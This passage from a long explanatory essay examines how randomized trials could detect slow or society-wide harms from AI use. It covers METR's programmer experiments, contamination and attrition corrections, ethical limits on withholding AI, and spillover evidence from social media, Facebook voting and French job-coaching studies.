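| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR believes that by early 2026 AI was speeding programmers up, probably by more than these figures suggest, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

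Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks makes the experiment underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and the other four take two hours each with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 92 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the six tasks that AI does not speed up, the experiment will show no time saved.

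Lower pay could also explain the refusals. METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50, and people may be less willing to give up a useful tool for a third of the money. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, though it accepts that the pay cut probably contributed. Because the pay and the tools changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Offering the old rate to a random subset of programmers would have helped to do so.

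Refusals before random assignment do less damage than refusals after it. If a programmer never submits a task, the comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks, but the result no longer describes programmers' work in general. Some programmers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that condition. This makes the comparison unfair, because the tasks people finish without AI may be easier than the ones they finish with it.

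In a study of slow harm, the refusals would probably hide damage, because the people least willing to give up AI may be the ones who have come to depend on it most. Without them, the study would cover only people who can easily do without AI. Participants in a long study would also have to give up far more than METR's did. Someone who will give up AI for a few afternoons at $150 an hour may refuse a commitment that lasts until 2046.

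The six ways forward that METR listed include running shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly paying more. These changes might persuade people to comply, but detecting a slow harm requires long experiments. METR could also set everyone a fixed task, so that nobody could hold back the tasks they wanted AI for. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from picking tasks to suit the random assignment, but METR expects it to make recruitment harder and reduce statistical power.

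The other three proposals are to observe how programmers use AI, to give them questionnaires, and to test AI systems on their own. None of these randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. In a later questionnaire by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers' estimates had been in the first experiment.

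Epoch AI, a research institute, faced the same difficulty when it studied how much time AI saves software engineers. It had no engineers working without AI to compare against, so it asked AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken unaided. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. A study of reasoning ability that lost its comparison group would also have to guess how well people would have reasoned without AI.

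### What happens when the comparison group uses AI

Some of the people who agree to go without AI will use it anyway. Let *c* be the share of the AI group that uses AI and *s* the share of the comparison group that does. If AI harms every user equally, the study will find:

measured effect = (*c* − *s*) × true effect

The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so contamination multiplies that number by 1/(*c* − *s*)². The table shows the consequences for a true loss of 0.05 SD when 95% of the AI group uses AI. If everyone in the AI group used AI and no one in the comparison group did, the study would need about 12,600 people.

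| Comparison group using AI | Measured loss | Sample multiplied by | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.04 SD | 1.6 | 19,600 |
| 75% | 0.01 SD | 25 | 314,000 |
| 85% | 0.005 SD | 100 | 1,256,000 |

METR's first experiment came close to the top row. Its programmers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where they could have, so *c* was about 84%. There were three breaches in 54 recordings, so *s* was about 6%. The gap of 78 percentage points would multiply the required sample by 1.6.

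Ordinary life is closer to the lower rows of the table. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a survey in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025. If the comparison group used these models at the same rate, the study would need 11 times as many people. A Pew Research Center survey, described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), gives a lower figure of 49%, up from 33% two years before. The figure depends on who is asked and what counts as use, but both surveys show rapid growth.

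There may be no comparison group left among students. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, found that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI in some form and that 94% used it to help with assessed work. If 95% of both the study group and the comparison group used AI, no sample would be large enough to detect its effects.

A study can also start with a clear difference between the two groups and lose it over time. If 15% of the comparison group used AI at the start and the share rose by five percentage points a year, it would reach 75% after 12 years. A harm that takes a decade to become visible would then appear just as the two groups' lives were becoming similar.

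Counting users also doesn't show how much each person uses AI. A comparison pupil who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as an AI-group pupil who uses it for every assignment. Researchers would do better to record how many hours pupils use AI and what they use it for. They also have to decide which products to forbid. METR let its programmers use search engines even on tasks where AI was forbidden, although some search engines use AI themselves. A ban on every product that uses AI would be hard to follow even for a week.

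*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring whether participants follow the rules and choosing groups that limit contact between users and non-users. Assigning whole schools helps limit contact but requires a larger sample. Monitoring is harder to extend over decades. METR's programmers recorded their screens for a few hours of paid work, but recording all of a family's phones and laptops for twenty years would put the family under surveillance.

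### Correcting for contamination

Researchers can estimate the true effect by dividing the measured effect by *c* − *s*. This is the simplest kind of instrumental-variable estimate. The lottery is the "instrument" because it changes whether people use AI and doesn't affect their scores in any other way. The Moving to Opportunity researchers made a similar correction. They started with the average gain for all children whose families were offered the restricted voucher, and estimated that the gain for those who moved was about twice as large.

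The corrected figure applies only to people whose AI use depended on the lottery, whom statisticians call compliers. If 95% of the AI group and 75% of the comparison group use AI, then out of every 100 people, 75 would use it whichever group they were in, five would never use it, and the other 20, the compliers, would use it only if assigned to the AI group. This assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the lottery assigns them.

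The corrected estimate covers only compliers, who may lose less from AI than other users do. If each complier loses 0.05 SD from using AI and each of the 75 determined users loses 0.20 SD, the corrected estimate will be 0.05 SD, although the average user in the AI group has lost 0.17 SD. The determined users lose just as much in the comparison group, so their losses cancel out.

The correction also doesn't make a small study large enough. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies both the estimated effect and its standard error by five, so the study still needs 25 times as many people. The correction can also mislead if the lottery affects people other than by changing their AI use. For example, parents whose children have to go without AI might hire a human tutor. Their children's scores would rise, and the estimate would wrongly count the difference as harm from AI.

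### Losing people over twenty years

If 3% of the remaining participants leave each year, 54% will be left after 20 years (0.97^20). To finish with 12,600 people, a study would have to recruit about 23,000. Recruiting the extra people would be expensive and would not remove the bias.

Attrition is differential when the two groups lose people at different rates or lose different kinds of people. Many researchers check only the rates. Suppose each group loses 20% of its members and those who remain have the same average score, so AI appears harmless. The people who left the AI group might be struggling pupils who would have scored 0.5 SD below those who stayed. Those who left the comparison group might be ambitious pupils who were tired of going without AI and would have scored 0.5 SD above those who stayed. With everyone included, the AI group would be 0.2 SD behind.

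*Attrition in Randomized Control Trials* (Molina Millan and Macours, 2017) describes a ten-year follow-up of a trial in Nicaragua that gave families cash, partly to keep children in school. After an ordinary search of the original communities, almost 30% of the participants were still missing. The survey team then searched throughout Nicaragua and Costa Rica, in an effort that lasted almost two years in all, and cut the missing share to 10%.

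Including the harder-to-find boys lowered the estimated gain in schooling from 0.61 years to 0.43 among those who had been 9 to 12 when the programme began. The estimated effect on work outside farming fell from 9 percentage points to 6. The two groups had lost similar shares of people at each stage of the search, so comparing those shares alone would not have revealed the problem. A quarter of the development trials that Molina Millan and Macours reviewed used only that check, and another 15% did not report even that.

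Intensive tracking can work for longer than ten years. The Indonesia Family Life Survey lost only 13% of its original target respondents in 21 years. Teams with less money can search for just a random sample of the missing people, as the Kenyan survey did, and weight each person they find to represent several others. Asking relatives about the missing people is a weaker substitute. In Nicaragua it reduced the error, but relying on it would still have overstated the programme's effect.

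Official registers can also help when people drop out. Someone who stops responding to the researchers may still pay tax, go to hospital or appear in court, and with permission the researchers can link those records to the group the lottery assigned. They can also use the registers to check whether the people who left differ from those who stayed. If dropouts from the AI group earn much less than its remaining members, but dropouts from the comparison group do not, the comparison of test scores is probably biased. However, most national registers do not cover participants who emigrate, and the registers do not record reasoning ability.

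### How much could the missing people change?

When people remain missing, researchers can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects compatible with what they know. Worst-case bounds assume only that the missing people's scores lie somewhere on the scale. Suppose a reasoning test is marked from 0 to 100, 20% of each group is missing, and the remaining members of each group average 60. If every missing AI user would have scored 0 and every missing member of the comparison group 100, the full averages would be 48 for AI users and 68 for the comparison group. If those missing scores were reversed, the averages would be 68 for AI users and 48 for the comparison group. The true effect of AI could therefore be anything from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 20.

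With a standard deviation of 15 points, the bounds run from −1.3 to +1.3 SD, which is too wide to detect a loss of 0.05 SD. To establish even the direction of such a loss by this method, a study would have to keep more than 99% of its members from start to finish.

Milder assumptions give narrower bounds. If the missing members of each group would have scored within 0.25 SD of those who stayed, the bounds in the same example shrink to −0.10 and +0.10 SD. That is still too wide to detect a small loss, but would be narrow enough to detect a loss of 0.2 SD. So a long study with ordinary attrition might credibly detect a large harm, but could detect a small one only if researchers had good reason to think the missing people resembled the rest.

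Lee bounds use the difference between the groups' dropout rates. If 90% of the AI group and 80% of the comparison group remain, researchers calculate the result twice, once without the highest-scoring ninth of the remaining AI users and once without the lowest-scoring ninth. The two results are the bounds. They are valid only if assignment to the AI group makes some people more likely to stay and nobody less likely, or the reverse. When both groups lose the same share, the two bounds are equal, which can be falsely reassuring. In Nicaragua, Lee bounds excluded the estimate that Molina Millan and Macours considered most reliable, which suggests that assignment there made some people more likely to stay and others less likely.

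The researchers preferred to give more weight to people who had been hard to find, because they believed these people resembled those still missing. In the simplest version, if 30 people out of 100 are missing at first and a determined search finds 20 of them, each of those 20 counts as one and a half people. The actual method also accounts for background characteristics such as family networks. The resemblance is plausible for migrants, but less so for people who left a study of AI because they wanted to use it.

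### Would it be right to withhold AI, or to impose it?

Medical researchers usually justify a lottery by equipoise, genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Short trials of AI give some support for such uncertainty. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than the others while they had the tool, but showed no sign of having learned more once it was taken away. Withholding AI would therefore have deprived them of useful help, though apparently not of knowledge.

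Requiring people to use AI has risks too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found, in experiments with 1,222 participants, that about ten minutes of AI help made people give up sooner and do worse on later problems than people who had never had the help. Ten minutes of AI use is an acceptable risk for an adult volunteer, but ten years might not be, especially if the researchers expect the effect to accumulate.

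Scarcity can also justify a lottery. The United States government did not have enough vouchers for every family in Moving to Opportunity, and Oregon did not have enough places in Medicaid, so drawing lots was a fair way to share them out. Basic AI tools are cheap or free, so a lottery that keeps people from using them denies them something they could otherwise have and needs a better reason.

Uncertainty about which group is better off can also end partway through the experiment. If an early result suggests that AI damages reasoning, researchers have a duty to warn the AI group, and perhaps to stop the experiment. They must let the comparison group use AI if the result suggests that people without it are losing jobs. An independent committee could review the results every few years under rules set in advance. But a slow harm may become clear only near the end, after the AI group has suffered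 most of it.

Adults can accept such risks for themselves if they are free to leave at any time. An ethical study therefore cannot prevent dropout, and the longer it lasts, the more reasons people will have to reconsider. Researchers could pay them to stay. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 6,300 people who go without AI would cost $126 million over 20 years. Because money can itself affect health and schooling, the AI group would need the same payment, doubling the cost. Large payments would also put the most pressure on poor families, because they need the money most.

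Children cannot consent to spending their whole childhood in one group. Parents can agree on their behalf, and researchers can ask the children again as they grow up, but a sixteen-year-old who regrets taking part cannot redo the previous ten years. Keeping a child from using any AI until adulthood might disadvantage them at school and at work. Giving a young child an unrestricted companion chatbot to see whether it does damage would be much harder to defend than such a ban.

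More modest trials with children could be ethical. Schools may already decide when pupils can use AI in lessons, so researchers could use a lottery to assign willing schools to policies that teachers consider acceptable. But such trials will mostly test products that researchers believe to be safe, such as tutors that give hints. No ethics committee would let researchers hand out the products that cause most concern, so evidence about those will have to come from people who chose to use them.

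### Communities that already live without AI

Some communities might seem to offer a comparison group without coercion. The Old Order Amish in North America, for example, limit their use of many technologies for religious reasons. They may well keep AI out of their homes for decades, which no research team could ask of volunteers.

But the Amish differ from their neighbours in far more than AI use. Amish children typically leave school at about 14, and most grow up speaking a German dialect at home. If their reasoning scores in 2045 differed from those of other Americans, schooling, language, religion or farm work could explain the gap. Comparing changes in scores instead of levels would help only if both populations would have changed in the same way without AI. Because community members follow similar rules, thousands of them also provide little more evidence than a few schools would. And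 anyone who badly wants to use AI can leave, so the community gradually loses the people most like its neighbours.

Individuals who avoid AI are a poor comparison for similar reasons. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, Parikh and colleagues found that 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41% of university graduates. In a town with 1,000 people from each of these groups, 64% of those who avoid AI would lack a diploma, compared with 31% of those who use it. The users would probably do better on a reasoning test even if AI had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for education would remove this difference, but probably not the differences in curiosity, health or kind of work that also affect whether people use AI.

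People who abstain from AI are still a useful comparison. If scores fell just as fast among Amish teenagers as among their neighbours, personal use of AI would be a less likely cause of the decline. But AI still affects abstainers indirectly, through hospitals, insurers and employers, so they cannot show what a society without it would be like.

### Earlier or later, and one AI or another

A study can delay people's use of AI instead of preventing it for life. For example, researchers could hold a lottery to decide which half of a set of schools introduces AI at age 11 and which half at 14. A three-year delay is much easier to accept than a thirty-year ban, and it resembles the age limits that parents and schools already set.

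Such a study is more likely to detect a harm that lasts. In the earlier example, AI lowers a pupil's reasoning ability by 0.02 SD every six months. If pupils never recover, those who started at 11 will be 0.12 SD behind when the others begin at 14, and the gap will remain for as long as both groups use AI. A trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 2,200 of them to detect that gap, provided they kept to their assignments. If pupils recover half the gap every six months, the early starters will be only 0.04 SD behind at 14, and by 17 the gap will be almost zero.

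In the second case, the difference disappears even though both groups are still 0.04 SD worse off at 17 than they would have been without AI, and will remain so for as long as they use it. The comparison shows only that starting early did no additional lasting damage. That would still give a government much of the evidence it needs to set an age limit. The tests at 14, before the later group begins, would also still compare AI use with no AI use.

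The effect of starting early is also hard to separate from the effect of using AI for longer. At 17, pupils who started at 11 have used AI for six years and those who started at 14 have used it for three, so either starting age or years of use could explain a difference between them. Researchers could test the later group again at 20, when it too has had six years, but those pupils would then be older than the early starters were when tested. Age always equals starting age plus years of use, so researchers can't change one of the three without changing at least one of the others.

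A study could also give everyone AI and compare different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had much less reason to refuse. But the pilot cannot show how much faster either group worked than it would have without AI.

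The Turkish maths trial could detect harm from the ordinary chatbot only because it had a third group with no AI. Comparing the two chatbots alone would have shown only that the hinting one was better. That is enough for a school that has already decided to use AI and needs to know which version to buy. But a government that wants to know whether AI is making its citizens worse at reasoning needs a comparison group without AI.

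Researchers running a study for decades would have to decide what to hold constant. The guidelines for AI trials recommend fixing the version of the model, which is sensible for an eight-hour experiment, but few pupils would accept a 2026 model in 2040. A long study could instead fix a rule, such as whether the tutor may give complete answers, and let the model improve. It could also vary habits, for instance by having some schools set aside one day a week for work without AI. Pupils could still ask another chatbot for the answers at home, so contamination would weaken these comparisons too.

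Trials that compare two kinds of AI would usually also need larger samples, because the two kinds are likely to differ less from each other than either does from no AI. If an ordinary chatbot sets pupils back by 0.05 SD and a more careful one by 0.02 SD, a trial needs about 35,000 pupils to detect the difference, against 12,600 to detect the ordinary chatbot's harm by comparing it with no AI. Whichever version they use, both groups grow up among the same employers, newspapers and government offices, so comparing them can't reveal any harm that reaches both equally through those institutions.

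## Can trials on individuals reveal effects that arise only at the scale of a society?

Trials on individuals miss most society-wide effects. If AI changes schools, employers and newspapers, it changes them for people who avoid AI as well as for people who use it, so comparing the two groups misses the change, however large the trial. Researchers can detect some of these effects by assigning whole groups, or by varying how many people in a town get a technology. A French experiment that did so found that a seemingly successful job programme had achieved almost nothing overall.

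### One teenager quits and her friends carry on

This problem has already come up in the dispute over social media. American teenagers' mental health has worsened since about 2012, and the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media can gradually make adolescents more anxious and depressed. Critics reply that people who give up social media in randomised trials feel only slightly better. In trials by Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025), people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left it for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.041 SD. The critics argue that if social media had caused most of the decline, giving it up should help much more.

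Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that randomized trials of social media use test a different claim from the one people worry about. The worry is about a generation of teenagers who joined social media together and used it for years. In a typical trial, people who have already used it for years give it up for a few weeks while their friends keep using it.

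Felton would settle the matter for 16-year-olds by comparing a group that had lived 14 years without social media and then two years with it to a group that had lived all 16 years without it. A typical trial instead compares teenagers who have used it for two years and three weeks with teenagers who used it for two years and then stopped for three weeks. Felton argues that small effects in such trials are weak evidence against social media having caused the decline in mental health, but does not claim that it did.

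He explains the importance of scale with a poorly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one resident quits, she still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so her risk of lung cancer falls by less than it would if everyone quit.

### Two effects and the gap between them

Potential outcomes make the difference exact. Let Y(own use, others' use) be a person's score on a reasoning test. Each entry is 1 for using AI and 0 for not using it, so Y(0, 1) is the score of someone who avoids AI while everyone else uses it. Then:

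individual effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

society-wide effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Felton averages such differences over a whole population and calls them local-intervention and global-intervention effects. Adding and subtracting Y(0, 1) shows how they are related:

society-wide effect = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

A trial in which individuals quit AI estimates only the left-hand bracket. The right-hand bracket is the effect of other people's AI use on someone who never uses it. Both groups in the trial experience this effect, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

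Suppose that using AI costs the user 0.02 SD of reasoning ability, and that universal use costs everyone a further 0.10 SD, perhaps because schools stop teaching people to build an argument. Relative to a world without AI, the scores in SD are:

| | Everyone else uses AI | Nobody else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| This person uses AI | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| This person does not | −0.10 | 0 |

AI has caused a loss of 0.12 SD in this society. A trial that asks individuals to quit compares people who keep using AI, at −0.12, with people who quit, at −0.10. It finds a loss of 0.02 SD, one sixth of the total, and would need about 78,500 people to detect it. A trial of ten million people would measure that 0.02 very precisely but still couldn't detect the other 0.10, because both groups experience it.

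Felton points out that if researchers recruit one pupil from each of many schools for a trial, no participant affects another, so the usual assumption of no interference holds among them. Classmates still affect the participants, but they affect the treatment and control groups alike. The trial therefore gives a sound estimate of the individual effect, but it is a mistake to treat this as an estimate of the society-wide effect.

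The individual effect is still the right one to use for some decisions. A parent deciding whether one child should have a chatbot can't change what other children do, so the parent needs to know what happens when a single child goes without. A minister considering a national age limit needs an estimate much closer to the society-wide effect.

### How other people's use reaches someone who abstains

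Felton describes four ways social media could affect a teenager, Alice, who has given it up. All four have plausible counterparts for AI.

Her friends may share content with her, such as posts they show her when they meet. Someone who avoids chatbots likewise reads emails, handouts and news stories that other people wrote with a chatbot.

Mental states can also be contagious. If social media makes Alice's friends anxious, some of their anxiety may spread to her. With AI, a habit might spread in the same way. Pupils who are used to a chatbot's help may give up on hard problems sooner, and a classmate who works without one may start to see giving up early as normal.

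Alice may also be left out if her friends now socialise mainly online, because she would miss their conversations and have fewer chances to see them in person. She might be less happy after quitting alone but happier if everyone quit, so a trial in which individuals quit alone could get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size. Similarly, a pupil who prefers to work through homework with classmates could have to choose between using a chatbot and working alone once all the others use one.

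Finally, institutions adapt. News organisations may publish gloomier stories because those spread further on social media, and Alice will read them whether or not she has an account. If employers stop trusting application letters, as in the earlier example, an applicant who writes her own letter suffers too. But adaptation can also reduce harm. Felton notes that widespread use may push social media companies to remove harmful content, and schools might respond to chatbots by having pupils write more essays under supervision.

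### Exposed to AI without using it

Parikh and colleagues took their distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research, where personal exposure is the amount of a pollutant someone takes in and ambient exposure is its concentration in the shared air. For AI, institutions may contribute even more to ambient exposure than friends do. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may have an insurance claim decided by AI, wait in an emergency department where software ranks the patients, or apply for a loan that an algorithm scores.

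A trial that randomly assigns people to use or avoid chatbots changes only their personal exposure to AI. Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly rejects one claim in 50, for chatbot users and abstainers alike. The trial would find no difference between the two groups, because using a chatbot does not affect a person's insurance claims, however much harm the insurer's AI does.

Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with pollution has limits. Ambient AI can help people as well as harm them, for instance if the software in the emergency department spots the sickest patients sooner. They also suggest that moderate exposure could be beneficial and heavy exposure harmful. The part of a society-wide effect that trials on individuals miss may therefore be a benefit, so researchers can't assume that the true harm is larger than the one they measured.

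### Votes that came through friends

Effects that pass between friends are the easiest of these to measure, and a trial on individuals can sometimes measure them. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial on adult American users who visited Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a message that encouraged them to vote, with a button for telling friends that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

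The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people shown a message with their friends' faces than among people shown no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

They then compared the friends of recipients with the friends of non-recipients, two groups that should have been alike in other respects because chance had decided who saw the message. For each close friend who had received the message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, and the average user had about ten close friends. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. James Fowler, one of the researchers, told National Geographic that they would have "missed the whole story" if they had measured only the direct effect.

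The ratio between the two numbers is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, and the effect per friend was only a little larger than chance might have produced. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, which produced an estimated 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. That is two votes through friends for each direct vote, compared with nearly five in 2010. Part of the difference may come from a stricter definition of a close friend, which left the average user with about five close friends. Researchers have no fixed multiplier to apply to a trial of AI.

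Facebook could find this effect because it knew who everyone's friends were and could check how those friends behaved. Researchers running an AI trial could copy the method by also testing the participants' classmates or colleagues. This would capture shared content and contagion among people who know each other, but it would still miss the effects of an employer's new hiring policy, which affects the friends of the treatment and control groups equally.

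### Effects that outlast their cause

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the voting experiment as an example of positive feedback, in which an effect on some people grows as they influence others. They add that negative feedback can shrink or even reverse an effect, and that a society usually contains both kinds of feedback.

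They also describe hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not return a system to its earlier state. Suppose researchers tested whether Duolingo, a language-learning app, teaches people a language by asking longtime users to stop for a week. The users would remain about as fluent, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

The earlier example of a pupil who loses 0.02 SD every six months shows how badly a quitting trial can mislead. Suppose that after ten years of AI use, half of a large group of such pupils give it up for six months:

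| | Quitters' gap | Continuing users' gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ground never returns | 0.40 SD | 0.42 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Half returns every six months | 0.02 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.02 SD |

The trial shows the same small difference in both cases, although the harm is about ten times as large in one as in the other. Comparing the quitters' scores before and after they quit would help distinguish the two cases, but pupils' scores also change with age and practice.

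A short trial of quitting can make a harmful product look beneficial. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a smoker who stops for two weeks may become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

There is some experimental evidence that the direction of a change matters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a trial on the social network X in which some people switched from a chronological feed to the company's algorithmic feed, and others switched the opposite way. The researchers detected an effect only among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. This fits the idea that the algorithm's influence on political opinions does not wear off quickly. However, the two groups had used different feeds before the trial, so they may also have differed in how easily their opinions changed.

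Institutions may recover from reliance on AI more slowly than people do. If a benefits office has relied on AI for ten years and its experienced caseworkers have retired, switching off the system for a month won't bring them back. The office may also be in a feedback loop, because the fewer staff who can check the system's decisions, the more the office has to rely on it. A short experiment there would mostly measure the disruption caused by switching the system off.

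### How much small trial effects count against large claims

The critics' case rests on many trials. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments and found an average effect on mental health that was not statistically different from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed that work and objected that it had not examined how the length of a break from social media changed the result. But longer breaks would still not test for effects at the scale of a society, because a person who takes a break alone is surrounded by people who haven't taken one.

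The critics can infer a small society-wide effect from small trial effects only if they assume that quitting undoes what joining did, that a few weeks reveal the effect of several years, and that a person who abstains in a society full of users is about as well off as a person in a society without any. The last assumption, in the notation above, is that Y(0, 1) is close to Y(0, 0). Trials of single quitters cannot test it, because none of their participants live in a society without the technology.

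But a much larger effect on abstainers than on users also needs explaining. A smoker in Felton usually takes in far more smoke than her neighbours do, so a trial in which individual residents quit should still find a substantial benefit if it lasted long enough. The individual effect can be a small fraction of the total only if most of the harm comes from something that people share regardless of their own habits. That is easy to believe of an insurer's decisions or a national newspaper's choice of stories, but harder to believe of a skill that people lose through lack of practice, since those who keep practising should keep it.

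Finding a small effect on individuals is therefore only limited evidence against claims of great harm. Suppose a minister considers three cases equally likely: AI does great harm mainly through each person's own use, it does great harm mainly through everyone's combined use, or it does little harm. A trial might find a small individual effect 5% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in each of the other two. After such a result, the minister should lower the estimated chance of great harm from 67% to 51%. Nearly all of that 51% is the chance of harm through everyone's combined use.

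Anyone who claims that trials on individuals miss a society-wide harm should have to say how that harm occurs and what evidence would show it. Otherwise, people could use the argument about scale to defend any claim against any trial result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials on social media to mostly underestimate effects, but accept that a trial can also overestimate them.

### Assigning groups instead of individuals

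Researchers can test for some of the effects that trials on individuals miss by assigning groups instead. If a lottery gives an AI tutor to whole schools, classmates adopt it together, so the trial includes their effects on one another. Such a trial needs many more pupils than one that assigns pupils individually. Researchers could also assign small groups of close friends, which Felton thinks might capture much of the effect if close friends influence one another most.

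On a social network, researchers can divide users into clusters with few friendships between them and assign everyone in a cluster to the same version of the feed. If people are assigned individually, someone given a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that technology companies have used such cluster methods for years to test their own products, while Meta's joint studies with academics on politics assigned people individually.

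Early signs suggest that quitting social media together differs from quitting alone. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that assigned people to leave social media in groups and found larger effects per person, though he calls the evidence only suggestive. Only about 33% of the other members of each group complied, so the trial fell far short of showing what happens when everyone leaves. In interviews after pilot restrictions for British 13- to 17-year-olds, the UK government (2026) found that lasting benefits seemed more likely when teenagers saw the limits as a shared norm. Those interviews were exploratory and can't establish cause.

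Partial compliance would matter less if effects grew in proportion to the number of people who took part, because a trial with one third of a school off AI would show about a third of the effect of the whole school being off it. But some effects may have a threshold. An employer might keep reading application letters when a third of them are machine-written, but stop when 80% are. Researchers can find out whether an effect has a threshold only by comparing places with different levels of use.

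### A job programme that moved people up the queue

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports such a comparison from France, where the government was paying private agencies to coach young graduates who had been out of steady work for at least six months. Earlier trials had found that this kind of coaching helped people find jobs, but the researchers suspected that the coached graduates might simply be taking jobs from other people.

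The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery decided whether the agencies in each area would offer coaching to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible graduates. A second lottery chose which graduates in each area got the offer. This gave the researchers two comparison groups, graduates without an offer in areas where others had one and graduates in areas with no coaching.

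After eight months, graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates without one in the same area. An ordinary trial would have stopped there and reported a success. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no coaching. Compared with those untouched areas, an offer raised a graduate's chances by only 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. (These results are for people who were not working at the start.)

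Only about a third of people offered coaching took it up, and Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 people coached, 36 found a stable job because of the programme. Those 1,000 shared their areas with about 2,300 uncoached people, 48 of whom missed out on a job as a result. The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, because the margin of error easily includes zero. If they had compared coached people only with their uncoached neighbours, they would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. The coached graduates' gains disappeared within a year.

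The results by share were much less clear. The table gives the change in the chance of a stable job, in percentage points:

| Share offered coaching | With an offer, compared with neighbours without one | Without an offer, compared with areas with no coaching | With an offer, compared with areas with no coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.4 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| 75% | +3.9 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
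| 100% | – | – | +2.0 |

The estimated losses among people without an offer grow as coaching spreads, as the musical-chairs explanation predicts. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the loss is the same regardless of the share of graduates offered coaching. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so increasing the share of graduates with an offer from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less than 10 percentage points.

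The evidence of displacement is moderate. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the usual 5%, and it came mainly from men. The loss was larger in places and months where jobs were scarce, as Crépon and colleagues' economic model had predicted. J-PAL puts it at 7.7 points under those conditions.

A trial of an AI tool that writes job applications could go wrong in the same way. If 100 people compete for 20 jobs and half of them get the tool, the users might win 14 of the jobs and the others six. The trial would seem to show that the tool more than doubles an applicant's chances. But if all 100 got the tool, there would still be only 20 jobs, so total employment would not change.

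Varying the share of people who use AI would also help with the earlier example, in which everyone loses 0.10 SD when everyone uses AI. If the loss grows in proportion to use and spreads only within a town, non-users in a town where half the people use AI would lose 0.05 SD. Researchers could detect this by comparing them with non-users in towns without AI, although such towns would be hard to find and even harder to keep free of AI.

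### What a whole town shares with the rest of the country

The French design worked because job markets were fairly local. Crépon and colleagues assumed that coaching in one area did not affect people in another. This was reasonable because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. The results also held when they left out the region around Lille, where areas with and without coaching lay side by side.

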